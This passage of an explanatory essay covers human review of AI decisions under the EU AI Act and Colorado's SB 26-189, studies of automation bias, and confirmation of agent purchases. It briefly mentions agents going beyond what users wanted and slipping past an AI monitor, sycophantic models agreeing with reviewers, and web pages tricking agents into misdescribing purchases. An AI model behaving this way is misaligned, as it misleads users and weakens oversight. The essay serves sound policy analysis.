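The AI Act regulates the tool as well as the decision. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The deployer must assign oversight to competent people, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

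Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the causes of the bias, which include the system's design and the setting in which people use it. The company that sells the claims tool can add a warning about overreliance, but it can't control whether an employee has 20 minutes or two for each claim. An authority would also find it hard to prove that an employee wasn't aware enough.

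Two other articles help the person affected. Article 26(11), reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them or assists in making them. This duty can cover a tool that only shows staff a score, which needs no AI notice under Article 50(1). The notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes, and the right to an explanation, according to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 86 gives someone who suffers a significant adverse decision the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Both articles apply even if a human took the final decision, so they cover cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. But the Act gives no general right to a new decision.

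*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that the European Parliament and the Council adopted in July, postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), such as credit scoring and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't postpone it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has no practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

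The amendment also keeps an exemption for older systems. If a company puts a high-risk tool into service before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that installs a credit tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid these duties indefinitely. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

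Even then, these articles may not protect the traveller. For insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. A tool that scores travel insurance claims does neither, so it probably isn't high-risk, even if the claim is for a large hospital bill. People refused a loan or a state benefit are better protected.

### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, but the state repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law concentrates on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

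Colorado's new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). This test is more sensible than one limited to decisions made "solely" by automated technology, because a company can't escape it by having an employee click "confirm". The law also counts a materially worse price or other term as an adverse outcome, not just a refusal, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

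SB 26-189 is due to apply to decisions from 1 January 2027, but two things could delay it. Skadden says the start date depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary rules by then, and Davis Wright Tremaine mentions a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI.

### When a reviewer reduces errors

All these laws assume that review improves decisions. Some arithmetic shows that it can easily make them worse.

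Suppose a claims tool makes 100 recommendations, and 10 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong ones, which removes 3 errors, but also overturns 5% of the 90 right ones, which adds 4.5. The total rises from 10 errors to 11.5, even though the reviewer is six times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one.

In general, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right ones the reviewer overturns. After the review, the error rate is

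*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

The left side is the errors that review removes, and the right side is the errors it adds. So for a yes-or-no decision, review helps only if more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. In the example, 3 of 7.5 changes are right.

The next table shows how many errors a reviewer has to catch to break even, if they wrongly overturn 5% of good recommendations.

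| Recommendations that are wrong | Share of errors the reviewer must correct |
|---|---|
| 30% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 2% | Impossible |

Review therefore gets harder to justify as the tool improves. The reviewer in the example would improve the results of a tool that was wrong more than one time in seven, but worsen those of a more accurate tool. People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

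The calculation counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. If all 100 recommendations are refusals, the reviewer prevents 3 wrongful refusals and causes 4.5 wrongful payments. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment should want the review, even though it increases the number of errors. A legislator could reasonably think so, since an insurer can afford a mistaken payment more easily than a patient can afford a hospital bill.

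### How well people do it

For many years the evidence came mainly from simpler AI systems. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments, most of them from before chatbots were widely used. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, but adding people made decisions worse when the AI was more accurate. Results varied widely between tasks.

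Newer experiments with language models suggest that fluent advice is hard to resist. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. Half the doctors received advice containing deliberate errors on three of the cases. They scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect the doctors, which is discouraging for a law that relies on awareness.

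*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, measured how correct and incorrect AI answers affect people's accuracy. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong, and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant was right. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

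A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) is closer to the situation Article 14 addresses. In it, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that either discriminated or had been designed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. The fair AI led to less gender bias, although the professionals' own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, many said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers can't be expected to correct an AI's bias if they share it or don't notice it.

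People don't always defer, however. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and so didn't benefit from a tool that was more accurate than most of them. In a county in Pennsylvania, a technical fault once caused a child-welfare tool to show staff the wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff were more likely to override a recommendation when the score was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had heard the phone call that reported the family, and could see other records. An employee reviewing the claims tool's recommendations has a similar advantage if they can ring the hospital, but not if they see only the score and a summary written by the same tool.

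### Ways to make review better

One popular proposal is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with other designs that force people to think. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. Reducing reliance isn't always an improvement. When Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had veterinary radiologists commit to a provisional answer first, the radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In the calculation's terms, *c* and *f* both rose, and when a tool is usually right, even a small rise in *f* can outweigh the benefit of a higher *c*. Deciding first also requires the reviewer to do the whole job, which removes most of the saving that led the insurer to buy the tool.

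Showing the AI's uncertainty is less burdensome. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a language model. When the model's answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, although they still followed some of its wrong answers. In Vaccaro's review, by contrast, showing an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

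Uncertainty may be more useful for deciding which cases people should review. Suppose the insurer can identify a group of claims on which the tool is wrong 25% of the time. The reviewer from the example would reduce the errors in 100 of those claims from 25 to about 21, without becoming more skilled. This depends on the tool's uncertainty being high for the claims it is likely to get wrong. No one would review its high-confidence mistakes, so the insurer would also need to check a random sample of the remaining claims.

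Reviewers also need time and authority to disagree, but the experiments suggest that these are not enough. Shaw and Nave varied time pressure in one experiment and offered payment and feedback for right answers in another, and in both, wrong AI answers still made people less accurate. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions, and found that people accepted more wrong ones when they had to supply a correction for every error they flagged. Many workplaces similarly let an employee agree with one click but require a written reason for an override. Asking for a short reason either way would at least make the effort equal. If reviewers can discuss a recommendation with the language model that made it, the model's sycophancy may also lead it to agree with whatever they already suspect.

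Companies can measure how often reviewers override the tool, but a rate of 1% might mean either that the tool is excellent or that reviewers aren't reading the cases. Setting a target rate would be worse, since reviewers could meet it by overturning recommendations at random. Measuring whether the overrides are right is more useful. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied bail decisions and estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A court with such figures could learn what the better judges noticed.

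An insurer could measure *c* and *f* directly by mixing test cases with known answers into the employee's normal work. Airports already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. With 100 test cases in which the AI's recommendation is wrong, the insurer could estimate the share its reviewers catch to within about 9 percentage points. It would need to intercept the test cases before they affected a real claim, and staff might resent the tests. But the results would give a regulator much better evidence than a written policy stating that trained humans review all decisions. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 clearly requires a company to have such evidence.

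### Confirming what an agent does

When an agent asks permission to buy something, a mistaken refusal does little harm because the user can ask again. Confirmation is therefore easier to justify than a review of claims. Suppose an agent picks a bad product 2% of the time, and its user catches 30% of those but also turns down 5% of good ones. Confirmation is still worthwhile if a bad purchase does more than about eight times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is plausible for travel insurance but not for washing-up liquid, which is a reason to let people set a price limit, as the proposed Digital Fairness Act would.

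People who review AI recommendations may come to approve them out of habit. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been fine. But hospitals have had the same problem for decades with computer warnings about drug safety. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings, often because so many were irrelevant.

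Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent work. In another analysis of Claude Code, from February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Watching and interrupting is a sensible way to supervise an hour of programming, but a purchase happens too quickly to interrupt.

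A second AI could approve the routine steps, so that a person sees only the doubtful ones. Anthropic built such a system for Claude Code, and in a small test it missed 17% of the actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks if the two had similar training.

The content of the request probably matters more than the number of clicks. "Shall I buy the Gold policy for €84?" encourages the traveller to say yes. A better request would compare the policy with what the traveller asked for: "You said you would be skiing. This policy doesn't cover skiing." The price and the seller should come from the payment system, not the agent's own text, because a web page may have tricked the agent into describing the purchase wrongly. Exclusions are harder because a person or a system has to summarise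 the policy.

Being able to cancel a purchase can make up for approving it carelessly. EU law usually gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from insurance they buy online, but not from travel policies that last less than a month. A traveller who tells an AI agent to "get me insured for Friday" will often be unable to withdraw, so the traveller should review the policy before confirming the purchase.

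### Responsibility and appeal

Defenders of human review can reply that reducing errors is only part of its purpose. If an insurer refuses to pay a hospital bill, someone should have to answer for it. The patient can ask a named employee for reasons and point out that the hospital used the wrong date, and the employee can make an exception that the tool's designers didn't foresee. Many people would want human review even if the tool alone made slightly fewer mistakes.

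A reviewer can take the blame for a decision without having had much control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. An employee is in that position if they have two minutes per claim, a tool they can't question and a manager who tracks their speed. Green argues that requiring oversight can also make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift responsibility away from the agency that chose to use it. He proposes that, before using an algorithm, agencies show that it is suitable and that people can actually oversee it as proposed, then submit the plan to public review.

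Appeals avoid some of these problems. The person who appeals often knows something the tool didn't, and appealed cases are more likely to be wrong than the average case, so reviewing them is more likely to help. In the United States, the research organisation KFF found that private Medicare plans for older and disabled people wholly or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals of advance approval that patients or doctors appealed in 2023. Those refusals came from people as well as software. But only about 12% of refusals were appealed. The other 88% stood, and nobody knows how many of them were wrong.

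An insurer could use successful appeals to find similar cases among people who never complained. If the traveller wins because the tool misread a foreign hospital's invoice, the insurer can find and reopen other claims with invoices from that hospital. This would help people who were too ill or too busy to object, and it would place responsibility with the company that runs the tool.
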